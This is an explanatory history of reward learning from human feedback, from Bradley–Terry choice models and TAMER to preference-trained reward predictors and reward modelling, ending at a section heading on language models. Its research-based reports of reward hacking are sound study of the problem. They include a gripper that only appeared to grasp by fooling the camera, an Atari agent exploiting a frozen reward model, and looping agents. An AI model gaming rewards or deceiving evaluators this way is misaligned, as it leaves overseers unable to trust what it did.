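The economist Gerard Debreu raised a different objection in a 1960 review of Luce's book. A customer might choose a record of a Debussy quartet over a record of a Beethoven symphony 60% of the time, and have no preference between that Beethoven record and one of the same symphony under another conductor. Under Luce's axiom, the three records have strengths of 3, 2 and 2, so when all three are on offer the customer chooses Debussy only 3 times in 7, or 43%. Adding a second recording of the same symphony would thus make a customer who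 usually buys Debussy usually buy Beethoven instead. The two Beethoven records would much more plausibly share the original 40%.

Debreu's example involves three options, but similarity also causes problems when there are only two. Someone who can't decide between a trip to Paris and a trip to Rome might still choose Paris with an extra dollar over Paris alone 99% of the time. The Bradley–Terry model then predicts that they will also choose Paris with the dollar over Rome 99% of the time, although the dollar would hardly affect that decision. Similar options are easy to compare because they differ in only one respect, but in the model, such a consistent choice always means a large difference in value.

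### A useful summary

Defenders of the model usually argue that it can be useful even if it is false. It summarises a large table of choices with one number per item, and it can rank items that nobody has compared directly. More realistic models need more data. Giving every item its own spread, for example, roughly doubles the number of quantities to estimate. When judges compare all pairs equally often, the Bradley–Terry ranking is the same as ranking by total wins, which is reasonable whether or not the formula describes how people choose.

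Most of the errors for Thurstone's offences were too small to matter for a rough ordering, which gives this defence some support. Anyone who has compared a pair often enough can also check the predicted percentage against the real one. The defence is weaker when judges compare only some of the pairs, because the summary then depends on which pairs they saw. Without the 100 comparisons of essays A and C, the model would have put B above C instead of C above B.

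## How did people return as the source of reward?

While psychologists and economists turned choices into scores, most designers of learning systems still wrote their rewards by hand. This could go wrong even with a simple goal. In 1998 Jette Randløv and Preben Alstrøm trained a program to ride a simulated bicycle to a target. They gave it a bonus for riding towards the target but no penalty for riding away, so the program learned to ride in circles near the start, earning the bonus on part of each circle.

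In 1999 Andrew Ng, Daishi Harada and Stuart Russell showed how to add such bonuses safely. The designer gives each state $s$ a number $\Phi(s)$, its potential, which might be higher the closer the bicycle is to the target. The bonus for a step from $s$ to $s'$ is then

$$F(s,s') = \gamma\,\Phi(s') - \Phi(s)$$

Suppose $\gamma$ is 1 and the potential rises by 1 for every metre closer to the goal. Riding 10 metres closer earns 10 and riding 10 metres away loses 10, so a full circle earns nothing. With $\gamma$ below 1, the discounted bonuses of an endless ride add up to $-\Phi(s_0)$, where $s_0$ is the starting state, whatever route the bicycle takes. Every policy's return changes by the same amount, so the best policy stays the best. Ng, Harada and Russell also proved that any other bonus for a step can make a wrong policy the best one in some environment.

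Researchers call this reward shaping. They borrowed the word from Skinner, whose trainers gave the only reward rather than adding a bonus to an existing one. The theorem protects a goal only if the designer has already expressed it as a reward, and for many tasks nobody could write such a reward. Knox and Stone (2008), in *TAMER*, give the example of driving fast while staying on the road and avoiding obstacles, and add that when a system serves people, the right behaviour may depend on the person. Researchers therefore tried letting people give the reward directly, inferring it from what people did, and asking people to rank behaviours.

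### A chat program with 254 trainers

LambdaMOO is a text-based online world whose users talk, wave and hug by typing commands. In September 1999, a program called Cobot joined its Living Room, a public room that usually held between five and twenty users. At first Cobot responded only when somebody addressed it, for example to ask who talked to whom. Its developers then wanted it to act unprompted. Isbell, Shelton and colleagues wrote in *Cobot* that the setting was too changeable for anyone to write rules for when a remark would be welcome, and that any such rules would soon have been out of date.

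From May to October 2000 the users supplied the reward instead, much as Turing had imagined a human trainer would. Every few minutes Cobot chose one of nine actions, such as introducing two users, reading out a sentence from the *Boston Globe*, starting a word game called a roll call, or staying silent. Users could type "reward" or "punish" at any time. A hug counted as a weaker reward and a spank as a weaker punishment. Cobot learned a separate policy for each user and mixed the policies of whoever was in the room, partly to stop its keenest trainers from deciding how it behaved towards everyone else.

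Cobot took 63,123 of these actions and received 3,171 rewards and punishments, about one for every 20 actions. Of the 254 users who gave any feedback, 218 gave it 20 times or fewer, and the policies Cobot learned for most users stayed close to random. One user, whom the paper calls User M, gave feedback 594 times. The policy for User M chose roll calls 99% of the time, compared with 22% for random choice, and this preference matched the pattern of M's rewards.

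The average reward, the usual measure of success, fell over the five months of the experiment. Isbell and colleagues give two reasons why this measure is misleading. Users valued novelty, so a joke they enjoyed in May could annoy them by August. Users also stopped giving feedback once they got what they wanted. User M, for example, gave less and less as Cobot's behaviour came to match M's wishes. Reward in a Markov decision process (MDP) is not affected by fatigue or loss of interest, whereas a silent user may be content, bored or away from the keyboard.

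*Cobot in LambdaMOO* (Isbell, Kearns and colleagues, 2006) describes how Cobot's statistics led users to compete for a higher rank on its list of favourite playmates. One boasted of having worked hard to overtake a rival. Since the list counted how often people interacted with Cobot, some of the hugs that later served as rewards could have been attempts to climb the list rather than signs of approval.

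### Teaching Sophie to bake a cake

Cobot's users came and went as they pleased and had no common task. Andrea Thomaz and her colleagues at the MIT Media Lab gave people a task and watched how they taught it. In their video game Sophie's Kitchen, a virtual robot named Sophie has to put flour and eggs in a bowl, stir them, transfer the batter to a tray and put the tray in the oven. The task has about 10,000 states. In *Reinforcement Learning with Human Teachers*, Thomaz, Hoffman and Breazeal (2006) asked 18 people to train Sophie by using a mouse to send it rewards between −1 and 1, and all but one succeeded. Sophie learned by Q-learning. Participants earned between $5 and $10, depending on how much of the cake Sophie could finish alone.

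Participants could also click on an object while sending a reward. The instructions said that the feedback would then be about that object, although the learning algorithm treated every reward alike. Fifteen of the 18 participants rewarded the bowl or the tray while it stood empty on the shelf in front of Sophie. Sophie had not yet done anything with the object that deserved praise, so the researchers concluded that these participants meant "take this one next". Q-learning cannot use a hint about the future. It credits the reward to Sophie's last action, so if Sophie had just put the eggs back on the shelf, the reward makes Sophie more likely to do that again.

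On average, 69.8% of a participant's rewards were positive. Sophie's improvement does not fully explain this, since most participants already gave more praise than punishment in the first quarter of their session, when Sophie did little right. Several said they thought Sophie would learn better from praise. Thomaz and colleagues also suspected that people gave up on punishment because Sophie did not visibly react to it.

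Feedback became more frequent over the first three quarters of the session, although the researchers had expected it to tail off, as it had with Cobot. Participants said they gave more rewards once they realised that Sophie was learning from them. The difference from Cobot is unsurprising, because these participants were paid by result for a single session, while Cobot's users had five months to get bored. In both cases, however, the amount of feedback given for the same action could vary with how the training was going.

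People had been sending several kinds of message through one number, so one remedy was to give them other ways to communicate. In *Socially Guided Machine Learning*, Thomaz and Breazeal (2005) let teachers right-click an object to draw a yellow square around it, and Sophie then chose among the actions involving that object. Sophie also looked at the objects it was considering before it acted, so a long hesitation showed the teacher where a hint would help. In *Reinforcement Learning with Human Teachers*, Thomaz and Breazeal (2006) tested this guidance with new users and found significant improvements on several measures of learning. They later found that people were less likely to use the reward for encouragement when they had a separate button for it.

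### Feedback as a verdict on an action

Too much praise can do more harm than a few misdirected hints. Suppose a trainer wants a robot to walk to a door, and gives +1 for each step forwards and only −0.5 for each step back. A learner that maximises the sum of its rewards should never go through the door, because each step forwards and back earns a net 0.5. The circling bicycle had the same problem, though a careless designer had set its rewards. *Interactive Learning from Policy-Dependent Human Feedback* (MacGlashan, Ho and colleagues, 2017) cites earlier research in which such "positive reward cycles" led to unintended behaviour.

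Knox and Stone avoided these cycles by not adding up the feedback. Their method, TAMER (Training an Agent Manually via Evaluative Reinforcement), assumes that an attentive trainer has thought about an action's consequences before pressing the button. The learner can therefore treat the feedback as a complete judgement of the action and only has to predict it.

1. The trainer watches the agent act and presses a key for good or bad.
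2. A model predicts the feedback for an action from features of its effect. In the game Tetris, one such feature is the change in the number of holes in the stack.
3. After each piece of feedback, the method adjusts the model's weights to reduce the error. If the trainer gives no feedback, the weights stay the same.
4. The agent takes the action with the highest predicted feedback and ignores everything that might follow.

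The third step uses Widrow and Hoff's 1960 supervised rule and treats the trainer's feedback as the correct output. In the terms used for the thermostat, TAMER learns a reward function and then acts with a discount factor of 0. The model can keep choosing actions after the trainer has left, which makes it an early form of reward model.

Nine people, four of them without a background in computer science, trained TAMER to play Tetris. Knox and Stone compared the number of lines their agents cleared per game with published results for programs that learned without a trainer:

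| Method | Lines in game 3 | Lines at its best | Games needed for its best |
|---|---|---|---|
| TAMER | 66 | 66 | 3 |
| Relational reinforcement learning | 5 | 50 | 120 |
| Policy iteration | about 0 | 3,183 | 1,500 |
| Cross-entropy method | about 0 | 348,895 | 5,000 |
| Genetic algorithm | about 0 | 586,103 | 3,000 |

TAMER's early lead reflects its trainers' knowledge of what a good Tetris position looks like, as well as their practice. *Interactively Shaping Agents via Human Reinforcement* (Knox and Stone, 2009) mentions that each had practised on two earlier runs. Most stopped giving feedback by the end of the fifth game because they did not think they could improve the agent further. Knox and Stone suspect that the agent's low peak performance was due mainly to the way the model updated its weights. Without more feedback, the agent could not have improved further anyway.

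In Tetris, the trainers had time to judge each move. In Mountain Car, where an underpowered car has to rock back and forth to get up a hill, the agent acted about every 150 milliseconds, faster than anyone can respond. TAMER therefore spread each piece of feedback over the actions of the preceding 0.2 to 0.6 seconds. With 19 trainers, its agents did better on average than a conventional learning program for the first five attempts. After that, the conventional program was about as good, at least when the researchers had tuned it for a run of 20 attempts.

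### A standard that moves

TAMER still assumes that the same action in the same situation deserves the same judgement. Knox and Stone suspected that trainers raise their standards as the agent improves, and chose a learning method that could adjust, but wrote in 2009 that they had not studied this experimentally. MacGlashan and colleagues tested it with people they recruited online. Participants taught a virtual dog to reach a yellow square as fast as possible without crossing green ones. After each step they moved a slider that ran from scolding and a mild electric shock to praise and treats, and the researchers recorded its position as a number from −50 to 50.

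In fact the dog's behaviour was fixed in advance. On its first two walks it went straight through the green squares, took a safe but roundabout route, or took the shortest safe route, depending on the participant's group. On the third walk every dog took the roundabout route. The feedback for the first step of that walk was as follows:

| First two walks | Average feedback | Median feedback |
|---|---|---|
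| Bad (through the green) | +9.8 | +24 |
| Alright (roundabout) | −18.3 | −23.5 |
| Good (shortest safe route) | −10.8 | −18 |

The dogs took the same step, but participants tended to reward it when the dog had been bad and punish it when the others took it. No function of the situation and the action alone can explain this difference. The result also suggests that fatigue is not the only reason trainers become less generous as training goes on, since all of these participants had watched the same number of walks.

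MacGlashan and colleagues propose that people's feedback resembles what reinforcement learning calls the advantage of an action:

$$A^\pi(s,a) = Q^\pi(s,a) - V^\pi(s)$$

Here $Q^\pi(s,a)$ is the expected return from taking action $a$ and then following the current policy $\pi$, and $V^\pi(s)$ is the expected return from following $\pi$ from the start. The advantage measures how much better or worse an action is than what the agent normally does. Suppose going through the green is worth 2, the roundabout route 6 and the shortest safe route 10. The roundabout route then has an advantage of +4 for a dog that always goes through the green, and −4 for a dog that always takes the shortest safe route.

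For a dog that already takes the roundabout route, the advantage is 0. Participants in that group gave average feedback of −18.3, significantly below zero, so the advantage does not describe their feedback well. They may have expected improvement and lost patience when none came, or they may have compared the dog's behavior with the instructions instead of with its past behavior.

Their learning method, COACH (Convergent Actor-Critic by Humans), uses the feedback to change the policy directly. Praise makes the latest action more probable, punishment makes it less probable, and silence changes nothing. People can therefore praise the agent less once it has learned something. TAMER would learn from the reduced praise that the action had become less good, and might switch to another. MacGlashan and colleagues report a case in which this made a robot unlearn what it knew. They used COACH to train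 a real robot in five behaviours. They also proved that the method converges to at least a locally best policy if the feedback equals the advantage or the expected return. The experiment with the dogs gives some reason to doubt that people's feedback meets this condition.

*Deep Reinforcement Learning from Policy-Dependent Human Feedback* (2019) adapted the method to neural networks that learn from raw images in the game Minecraft. An unrelated method from 2015 is also called COACH, short for "corrective advice communicated by humans". *Learning Gaussian Policies from Corrective Human Feedback* (2019) explains that a person using this older method sends +1 or −1 to correct the action, much as a teacher might say "more to the left", rather than to score it.

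### Inferring the reward from behaviour

All these methods require a person to sit and watch, but people also reveal something about their goals by what they do, without pressing any buttons. In 2000 Ng and Russell published *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*. Inverse reinforcement learning assumes that a person's behaviour is the best possible and looks for the reward behind it, whereas ordinary reinforcement learning starts with a reward and looks for the best behaviour.

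The Bellman equation shows which rewards qualify. Let $R$ list the reward for being in each state. Let $P_\pi$ contain the probabilities of moving from each state to each other state under the observed behaviour, and $P_a$ the same probabilities if the person took action $a$ instead. The behaviour is optimal if, for every action $a$,

$$(P_\pi - P_a)\,(I - \gamma P_\pi)^{-1} R \;\ge\; 0$$

Multiplying the rewards by the matrix $(I - \gamma P_\pi)^{-1}$, where $I$ is the identity matrix, gives the value of each state under the observed behaviour. The condition requires that no other first step leads to states of higher value on average.

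A two-room flat shows how little this settles. At every step, a person can stay where they are or change rooms, and they always go to the kitchen and stay there. The reward is $k$ for being in the kitchen and $h$ for being in the hall, with a discount factor of 0.9.

1. Staying in the kitchen forever is worth $k + 0.9k + 0.81k + \cdots$, which is $10k$.
2. Starting in the hall and going to the kitchen is worth $h + 9k$.
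3. The behaviour is optimal if the kitchen is worth at least as much as the hall, so $10k \ge h + 9k$.
4. This simplifies to $k \ge h$.

Rewards of 1 for the kitchen and 0 for the hall fit the expert's behaviour, and so do 100 and 99, or −4 and −5. Rewards of 0 and 0 also fit, because every behaviour is then optimal. The Gradient's *Learning from humans* points out that a reward of zero everywhere is always a possible solution, whatever the expert does. If rewards may depend on the step as well as the state, there are infinitely many more solutions, because the shaping theorem of 1999 shows that adding any potential-based bonus leaves the best behaviour unchanged.

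Some of these differences are harmless because the rewards lead to the same behaviour everywhere. Others matter when something changes. For example, the person may go to the kitchen for the fridge or for the view from the window, and both explanations fit equally well until somebody moves the fridge into the hall. If the person wanted the fridge, a system that had learned to value the view would still go to the kitchen window.

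To choose among the solutions, Ng and Russell looked for a reward that makes the observed actions better than the alternatives by as wide a margin as possible, with a limit on the size of the rewards. If the limit in the flat is 1 in either direction, the kitchen gets 1 and the hall gets −1. The hall gets −1 only because that widens the margin; nothing the person did suggests that they dislike it. Ng and Russell also subtracted a penalty for large rewards, to favour simple solutions in which most states have a reward of zero, but too heavy a penalty brings back the solution in which every reward is zero. In teaching slides, Brown University (2024) describes their original algorithm as not very practical but an important first step.

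In 2004 Pieter Abbeel and Ng found a way to imitate an expert without identifying the true reward. They assumed that the reward is a weighted sum of known features, such as a car's speed, its lane and whether it has hit anything, with unknown weights. Their algorithm looks for a policy whose expected discounted total of each feature matches the expert's. If the totals match, the policy earns the same return as the expert whatever the true weights are, even if the algorithm estimates them wrongly.

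This guarantee depends on the list of features, which a designer still has to write. If the driver also brakes gently for a passenger who gets carsick, and the list doesn't include braking, a policy can match all the totals and still make the passenger ill. The method also needs someone who can do the task. Knox and Stone mention helicopters that only an expert can fly and robots with more moving parts than a person can control at once. In such cases, people may still be able to recognise good behaviour.

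### Ranking what the machine did

Around 2011 several groups tried a less demanding use of this ability, asking people only which of two behaviours was better. Riad Akrour, Marc Schoenauer and Michèle Sebag were interested in swarms of small robots. An expert can hardly write a reward for a swarm, and can't demonstrate what each robot should do, but can watch two attempts and say which went better. Their system learned to score whole behaviours from these rankings, searched for a behaviour with a higher score, and asked the expert to compare it with the best one so far. In 2012 they added a method for choosing the most informative behaviour to show next, and reported that a couple of dozen rankings were enough to learn a competent policy for Mountain Car and for a simulated cancer treatment.

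Johannes Fürnkranz, Eyke Hüllermeier and colleagues used cancer treatment to show how arbitrary numerical rewards can be. An earlier study had scored a patient's death as −60, on the same scale as changes in tumour size, and nobody could say why it should be −60 instead of −600. They replaced the scale with comparisons, in which a treatment the patient survived was better than one the patient did not survive. If the patient survived both, one treatment was better only if it led to both a smaller tumour and less severe side effects. Otherwise the two remained unranked, which single numerical scores do not allow. Their algorithm used the comparisons to learn a ranking of the available actions in each state.

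Aaron Wilson, Alan Fern and Prasad Tadepalli shortened the behaviour an expert has to watch. In their 2012 method, the expert compares two brief stretches of behaviour and picks the one closer to what they have in mind. The method selects pairs whose comparison should be most informative, and estimates the expert's intended policy directly, without learning a reward first.

The case for comparisons drew on people's trouble with scores. A trainer who gives scores has to invent a scale and stick to it, and the experiment with the dogs suggests that people don't stick to it. The participants' verdict on the roundabout route changed with the dog's record, but they would probably have ranked it between the other two routes whatever the dog had done before. People judge two behaviours shown together by the same standard, even if they used a different one yesterday. A general tendency to praise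 doesn't affect the comparison either, since it favours both equally. Comparisons don't correct for boredom, however, and Cobot's users would have ranked a stale joke lower in August than in May.

Comparisons also have a drawback. A TAMER trainer comments on individual moves, but someone who ranks two whole attempts gives a single answer that doesn't indicate which part of the better attempt made the difference. The algorithm then has to solve the credit-assignment problem, which TAMER had largely left to the trainer.

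These experiments did not establish that people find comparisons easier or make them more reliably. Fürnkranz, Hüllermeier and colleagues calculated their comparisons from the outcomes of simulations, and Wilson, Fern and Tadepalli generated the expert's answers from their own statistical model. Such tests show that an algorithm can learn from comparisons, but a simulated expert shows no fatigue or inconsistency unless the researchers program it in. Non-expert users supplied the comparisons for the deep-learning system of 2017.

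Tarakli and Di Nuovo later tested directly how people experience the two methods in *User perception of Teachable Robots*. The 138 participants whose responses they analysed considered scoring a robot's behaviour and choosing between behaviours equally user-friendly. Participants found the robot more responsive when they could score it, while choosing between behaviours gave results similar to downloading a skill to the robot.

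## How did comparisons come to train a reward model?

The comparison methods of 2011 and 2012 worked on small tasks, often with a simulated expert giving the answers. A program that learns an Atari video game by trial and error may need thousands of hours of play, more than any trainer can watch. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (2017), Christiano, Leike and colleagues therefore trained a neural network to predict people's judgements, and the agent learned from the predictions. People had to judge only about 0.1% of the agent's behaviour. TAMER had earlier done something similar in simpler tasks, with scores for single actions.

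Paul Christiano, Tom Brown and Dario Amodei worked at OpenAI, and Jan Leike, Miljan Martic and Shane Legg at DeepMind. Their motive was partly safety. Nobody knows how to write a reward for cleaning a table or scrambling an egg, and a simpler reward can produce the wrong behaviour, as it did with the circling bicycle. The paper links this difficulty to concerns about AI systems whose objectives conflict with people's values. OpenAI's announcement, *Learning from human preferences* (2017), warns that getting a complex goal slightly wrong can lead to dangerous behaviour. OpenAI hoped to remove the need for people to write goals at all.

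### The training loop

The system repeats four steps, which run at the same time rather than in turns.

1. The agent plays the game or moves the robot, and an ordinary reinforcement learning algorithm adjusts its policy to earn more predicted reward.
2. The system takes two clips of this behaviour, each one to two seconds long, and shows them to a person, who chooses the left clip, the right clip, "tie" or "can't tell". A tie counts as half a vote for each clip, and the system discards any "can't tell".
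3. A neural network called the reward predictor learns to give every moment of behaviour a number, so that the sums for whole clips explain the choices.
4. The agent trains on the updated predictions. Its behaviour changes, and new clips come from the new behaviour.

The system trains three reward predictors, each on its own random sample of the comparisons, and averages their predictions. It draws ten times as many pairs of clips as it needs and shows people the pairs on which the predictors disagree most.

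The researchers also removed other clues about the goal. They blacked out the score in the Atari games, and they kept attempts from ending early when a robot fell over, because an early ending would have given the agent information about the task.

The reward predictor uses the Bradley–Terry model, with the sum of the predicted rewards as a clip's score:

$$\hat P(\sigma^1 \succ \sigma^2) = \frac{e^{\sum_t \hat r(o^1_t,\,a^1_t)}}{e^{\sum_t \hat r(o^1_t,\,a^1_t)} + e^{\sum_t \hat r(o^2_t,\,a^2_t)}}$$

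Here $\sigma^1$ and $\sigma^2$ are the clips, $o_t$ and $a_t$ are what the agent observes and does at moment $t$, and $\hat r$ is the predicted reward. Suppose each clip has only four moments (the Atari clips had 25):

| Clip | Predicted rewards | Sum |
|---|---|---|
| Left | 0.2, 0.5, 0.9, 0.4 | 2.0 |
| Right | 0.3, 0.1, 0.4, 0.2 | 1.0 |

1. The sums differ by 1, so the formula gives a 73% chance that the person will choose the left clip.
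2. Christiano and colleagues assume that 10% of answers are random. This changes the prediction to 0.9 × 73% + 5%, or 71%.
3. The person chooses the right clip, which had a predicted chance of 29%. The error is the negative logarithm of this probability, 1.23. If the person had chosen the left clip, it would have been 0.35.
4. To reduce the error, training lowers the numbers for the left clip and raises those for the right.

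The formula contains only the sums, so a single comparison can't show which of the four moments mattered, but further comparisons can. If people keep preferring clips in which an enemy ship explodes, whatever else happens in them, the reward model will give the explosion a high number.

The allowance for random answers matters most when one clip is much better than the other, because people sometimes press the wrong key even then. If the sums differ by 10, a wrong key press causes an error of 10 without the allowance but only 3 with it, so it distorts the predictor less.

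### Robots, games and a backflip

| Task | Comparisons | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Eight simulated robot tasks | 700 per task | Nearly as good as training on the true reward |
| Seven Atari games | 5,500 per game | Better than training on the score in one game, failure in another, mixed in the rest |
| Backflip by a one-legged robot | 900 | Flips repeatedly and lands upright |
| Moving forward on one leg | 800 | Succeeds |
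| Keeping level with other cars in the racing game Enduro | About 1,300 | Succeeds much of the time, but changes of background confuse the agent |

Contractors supplied most of the labels for the robot tasks and the Atari games. Each comparison took them three to five seconds. The researchers checked the results against those from an artificial labeller, which always chose the clip with more true reward. In the robot tasks, human labels ranged from half as efficient as artificial ones to equally efficient. But each result with human labels comes from a single run, while those with artificial labels are averages of three or five runs, so small differences mean little.

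People sometimes provided better guidance than the official reward. In Enduro, the score rises when the agent overtakes other cars, but an agent steering at random rarely does so. The contractors tended to prefer any progress towards overtaking, and the agent trained on their preferences outscored one trained on the score with the same algorithm.

In Qbert, another Atari game, the agent never got past the first level with human labels, perhaps because short clips of the game are confusing. Leike, Martic and Legg (2017) write in DeepMind's announcement, *Learning through human feedback*, that the system "failed to work at all" in games like Qbert and Breakout. But with artificial labels it did learn something in Breakout, though it never matched an agent trained on the score.

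According to OpenAI, labelling for the backflip took less than an hour, while the robot accumulated about 70 hours of simulated practice. The task had no official reward for comparison, so the researchers spent two hours writing one by hand. That reward also produced a backflip, but they found it much less elegant. The comparison shows that the method can work, but it is hardly an impartial test, because the researchers supplied the labels for the first backflip and judged both.

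When the researchers collected all the labels at the start, the predictor became unreliable as the agent improved and reached situations unlike those in the labelled clips. In Pong, some agents learned to avoid losing points but not to score any, which led to extremely long rallies. Labelling during training helps prevent this, because people can mark down odd behaviour when it appears.

OpenAI's announcement describes a robot that was supposed to grasp an object but learned to hold its gripper between the object and the camera, so that it only appeared to grasp it. More labels would not have helped, because the people who saw the clips judged honestly and were wrong. The researchers fixed the problem by adding thick white lines to the scene, which made depth easier to judge.

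Christiano and colleagues also removed parts of the system to see which ones mattered. In some tasks, choosing pairs by disagreement worked worse than choosing them at random. They say people found it much easier to compare clips consistently than to score them consistently, but they report no measurements of this. They also used artificial labels to test whether the system learned better from comparisons or from scores. Comparisons worked much better in the robot tasks, but neither was consistently better in the Atari games.

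The system was cheap enough to be practical. Christiano and colleagues estimated that 5,000 labels for an Atari game would cost about $36 at the US minimum wage, compared with about $25 for computing.

### Do people add up rewards?

The formula assumes that people compare clips by the total reward in each, regardless of what happens before or after. The instructions encouraged contractors to judge this way by telling them to pick the clip in which "better things happen" and to consider only what they saw.

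Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues (2022), in *Models of human preference for learning reward functions*, doubt that people do this. They propose that people judge how far the behaviour in a clip falls short of the best available, which they call its regret. If every action has a certain result, the regret of a clip is

$$\text{regret}(\sigma) = V^*(s_{\text{start}}) - \Bigl(\sum_t r_t + V^*(s_{\text{end}})\Bigr)$$

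where $V^*(s)$ is the highest return available from state $s$. The formula measures how much return the agent has given up during the clip. When chance affects the result, Knox and colleagues instead add up the shortfall of each action, so that a good decision with an unlucky result still has no regret. The Bradley–Terry model then uses the regret with a minus sign as the clip's score.

Suppose a van is five steps from its destination and each step costs 1, so its best possible return is −5. One clip shows it taking two steps towards the destination, and another shows it taking two steps away:

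| Clip | Reward in the clip | Best return from the end | Regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two steps towards | −2 | −3 | 0 |
| Two steps away | −2 | −7 | 4 |

The sums are equal, so the 2017 formula predicts an even split. The regret model predicts that 98% of choices will favour the van that gets closer, which seems much more likely.

In another example from the paper, one car is speeding towards a wall but hasn't hit it when the clip ends, while another scrapes the wall as it escapes a crash. The first clip has the higher summed reward because only the second contains a collision. A contractor who followed the 2017 instructions exactly would have had to choose the first clip.

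### What comparisons could reveal

Knox and colleagues also asked how much a learner could find out from each kind of judgement. They considered unlimited comparisons covering every pair of clips and following one of the two models exactly. The model is identifiable if fitting it to these comparisons always produces a reward with the same best policies as the original. They proved that the regret model is identifiable. Only clips containing only best actions have a regret of 0, so the top-ranked clips show which actions are best.

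The summed-reward model can fail in three situations:

- People's answers never vary. Imagine a choice between a safe option worth 0 and a gamble with equal chances of losing 10 and winning a prize. The gamble is worth taking only if the prize is more than 10. But anyone who judges finished clips by their reward ranks winning first, the safe option second and losing last, whether the prize is 9 or 11. If their answers vary, the percentages can reveal the size of the prize.
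- Attempts can differ in length. If the van earns 1 per step instead of losing 1, two clips of equal length gain the same amount, so the predicted choices don't change. But the van now does best by never reaching its destination.
- Each clip contains only one step. The discount factor then has no effect on the comparisons, so nobody can recover it from them.

Christiano and colleagues had avoided the problem of varying lengths when they removed early endings.

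These proofs concern hypothetical people who follow a model exactly. To see what real people do, Knox and colleagues recruited participants online and taught them a game in which a van makes deliveries on a 10-by-10 grid. Reaching the destination earned $50, hitting a sheep lost $50, and each step cost money. Participants drove the van and then compared 40 to 50 pairs of clips. After excluding those who seemed to have misunderstood the task, the researchers had 1,812 comparisons from 50 people.

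The average error, measured as in the worked example, was 0.69 for guessing, 0.62 for summed reward and 0.57 for regret. Roughly, the regret model gave people's actual answers a probability of 57%, and the summed-reward model 54%. The regret model described people's answers better, but neither model described them very well. However, no model could have done better than guessing on the pairs that people considered equal.

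The difference mattered most when there were few labels. With about 180 comparisons or more, the rewards learned under either model led to nearly perfect driving, but with about 18 to 90, those learned under the regret model did so more often. The researchers had collected some of the comparisons specifically to help the summed-reward model; without them, it did worse than a van moving at random.

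Still, this was one small game, and the participants knew its rewards. The regret model assumes that people can recognise the best behaviour, which they are less likely to do in a task they don't understand. It is also harder to use, because the best possible return has to be recalculated or estimated whenever the learned reward changes.

According to *SP3O* (2026), most work on learning from preferences still assumes that people judge behaviour by its summed reward. It proposes a compromise in which people consider where the behaviour they are watching is likely to lead, without having to know the best alternative. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) compares whole attempts instead of using summed reward to simulate people's judgements of short clips. Comparing whole attempts makes it harder to tell which actions deserve credit.

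Researchers can also try to change people's answers to fit the model. *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF* (2025) describes experiments with different training and screen designs, including one that showed participants the regret or summed reward of each clip. The 2017 instructions were arguably a similar attempt.

### Mistaking advantage for reward

If people judge by regret, it is surprising that the 2017 system worked so well. *Learning Optimal Advantage from Preferences and Mistaking it for Reward* (Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues, 2023) offers an explanation. The predictor only needs to find a number for each step so that the sums explain people's choices. If the choices depend on regret, this number is the step's optimal advantage, which is 0 for a best action and negative for any other. For the van, a step towards the destination has an advantage of 0,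 while a step away has an advantage of −2 because it adds two steps to the trip, the step itself and another to undo it.

An agent that treats these advantages as rewards still learns to drive to the destination. Knox and colleagues proved that the best policies stay the same if the advantages are exactly right. Using them as rewards is a form of reward shaping with the best possible return as the potential, so the action with the highest immediate reward is the best one. In their simulations, Q-learning needed less experience when trained on the learned advantages than on the true reward. This would also fit the success in Enduro, where people rewarded progress before it affected the score.

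But a predictor doesn't learn the advantages exactly. Suppose it adds 1.5 to every step. The two clips in a comparison gain equally, so it predicts people's choices as well as before. A step towards the destination now earns 1.5 and a step away −0.5. The van can earn 1 each time it goes back and forth, so it never arrives. An error in the other direction can make an agent end a task that it should continue.

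Such errors become less common, but don't disappear, if the comparisons include the moments after a task has ended. These moments all have a reward of 0, which anchors the scale. All the choices in this study came from a program that followed the regret model, so the explanation for the 2017 results holds only to the extent that people follow it too. Knox and colleagues warn against concluding that it is safe to rely on summed reward.

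They interpret the training of chat assistants in the same way, as learning an advantage and using it as a reward. That training usually treats a whole answer as one step, and according to *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF*, this largely removes the practical difference between the models.

### From a method to a research programme

In 2018 a DeepMind group that included three of the 2017 researchers proposed extending the method far beyond games. In *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling*, Leike, Krueger and colleagues (2018) propose the same combination of a learned reward and an agent trained on it as a way to create agents that behave as their users intend. They call this reward modelling. It separates what the agent should achieve from how it achieves it, so developers can check the goal on its own and later give it to a more capable agent.

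"Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling" (2018) assumes that a system can learn people's intentions accurately enough, and that for many tasks it is easier to judge a result than to produce it. The paper acknowledges that judging the answer to a yes-or-no question can be as hard as answering it, but suggests that an explanation would be easier to check than to produce.

They also argue that a suitable reward exists if acceptable behaviour is possible, since the agent could be rewarded whenever its whole history is acceptable. This avoids the limits of Markov rewards, but it doesn't show that a network could learn such a reward from a realistic number of judgements.

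Some results are too complex for people to judge alone. Leike and colleagues propose using agents trained on simpler tasks to help, a scheme they call recursive reward modelling. A person judging a novel written by an agent, for example, might use assistants that summarise the plot, check the grammar and follow the development of the characters. People would train these assistants by reward modelling too, since each has an easier job than writing the novel. It was an open question whether small errors by the assistants would grow from one round to the next.

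Borja Ibarz and colleagues stopped updating a fully trained reward model and used it to train a new agent on an Atari game. The predicted reward kept rising while the real score collapsed, because the agent had learned to exploit the model's errors. Leike and colleagues call this kind of problem possibly the greatest weakness of reward modelling. They suggest several remedies, including continued feedback during training, but do not promise that any will be enough.

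They leave open whose preferences an agent should follow and how to combine different people's preferences. They claim their approach is "agnostic to the ethical paradigm", to the user's preferences and to the legal or social framework, provided that people can supply enough feedback. This is true in the sense that the same procedure can fit a reward model to kind or cruel choices. But the claim, which later critics dispute, applies to one agent with one user. In the 2017 experiments, different contractors could label the same run, and Christiano and colleagues suspected that inconsistency between them was one reason human labels sometimes worked less well than artificial ones.

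## What changed when the method was applied to language models?

A language model can write fluent text before anyone rewards it, whereas an Atari agent starts by pressing buttons at random. Researchers can use the game's score to check what the Atari agent has learned, but a summary has no built-in score for quality. They had been training text generators on automatic measures such as ROUGE, which counts the words and phrases a summary shares with one written by a person, but these measures often don't match readers' judgements. Between 2019 and 2022, four papers from OpenAI and Anthropic replaced them with a reward model trained on people's choices.

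### The copying summarisers

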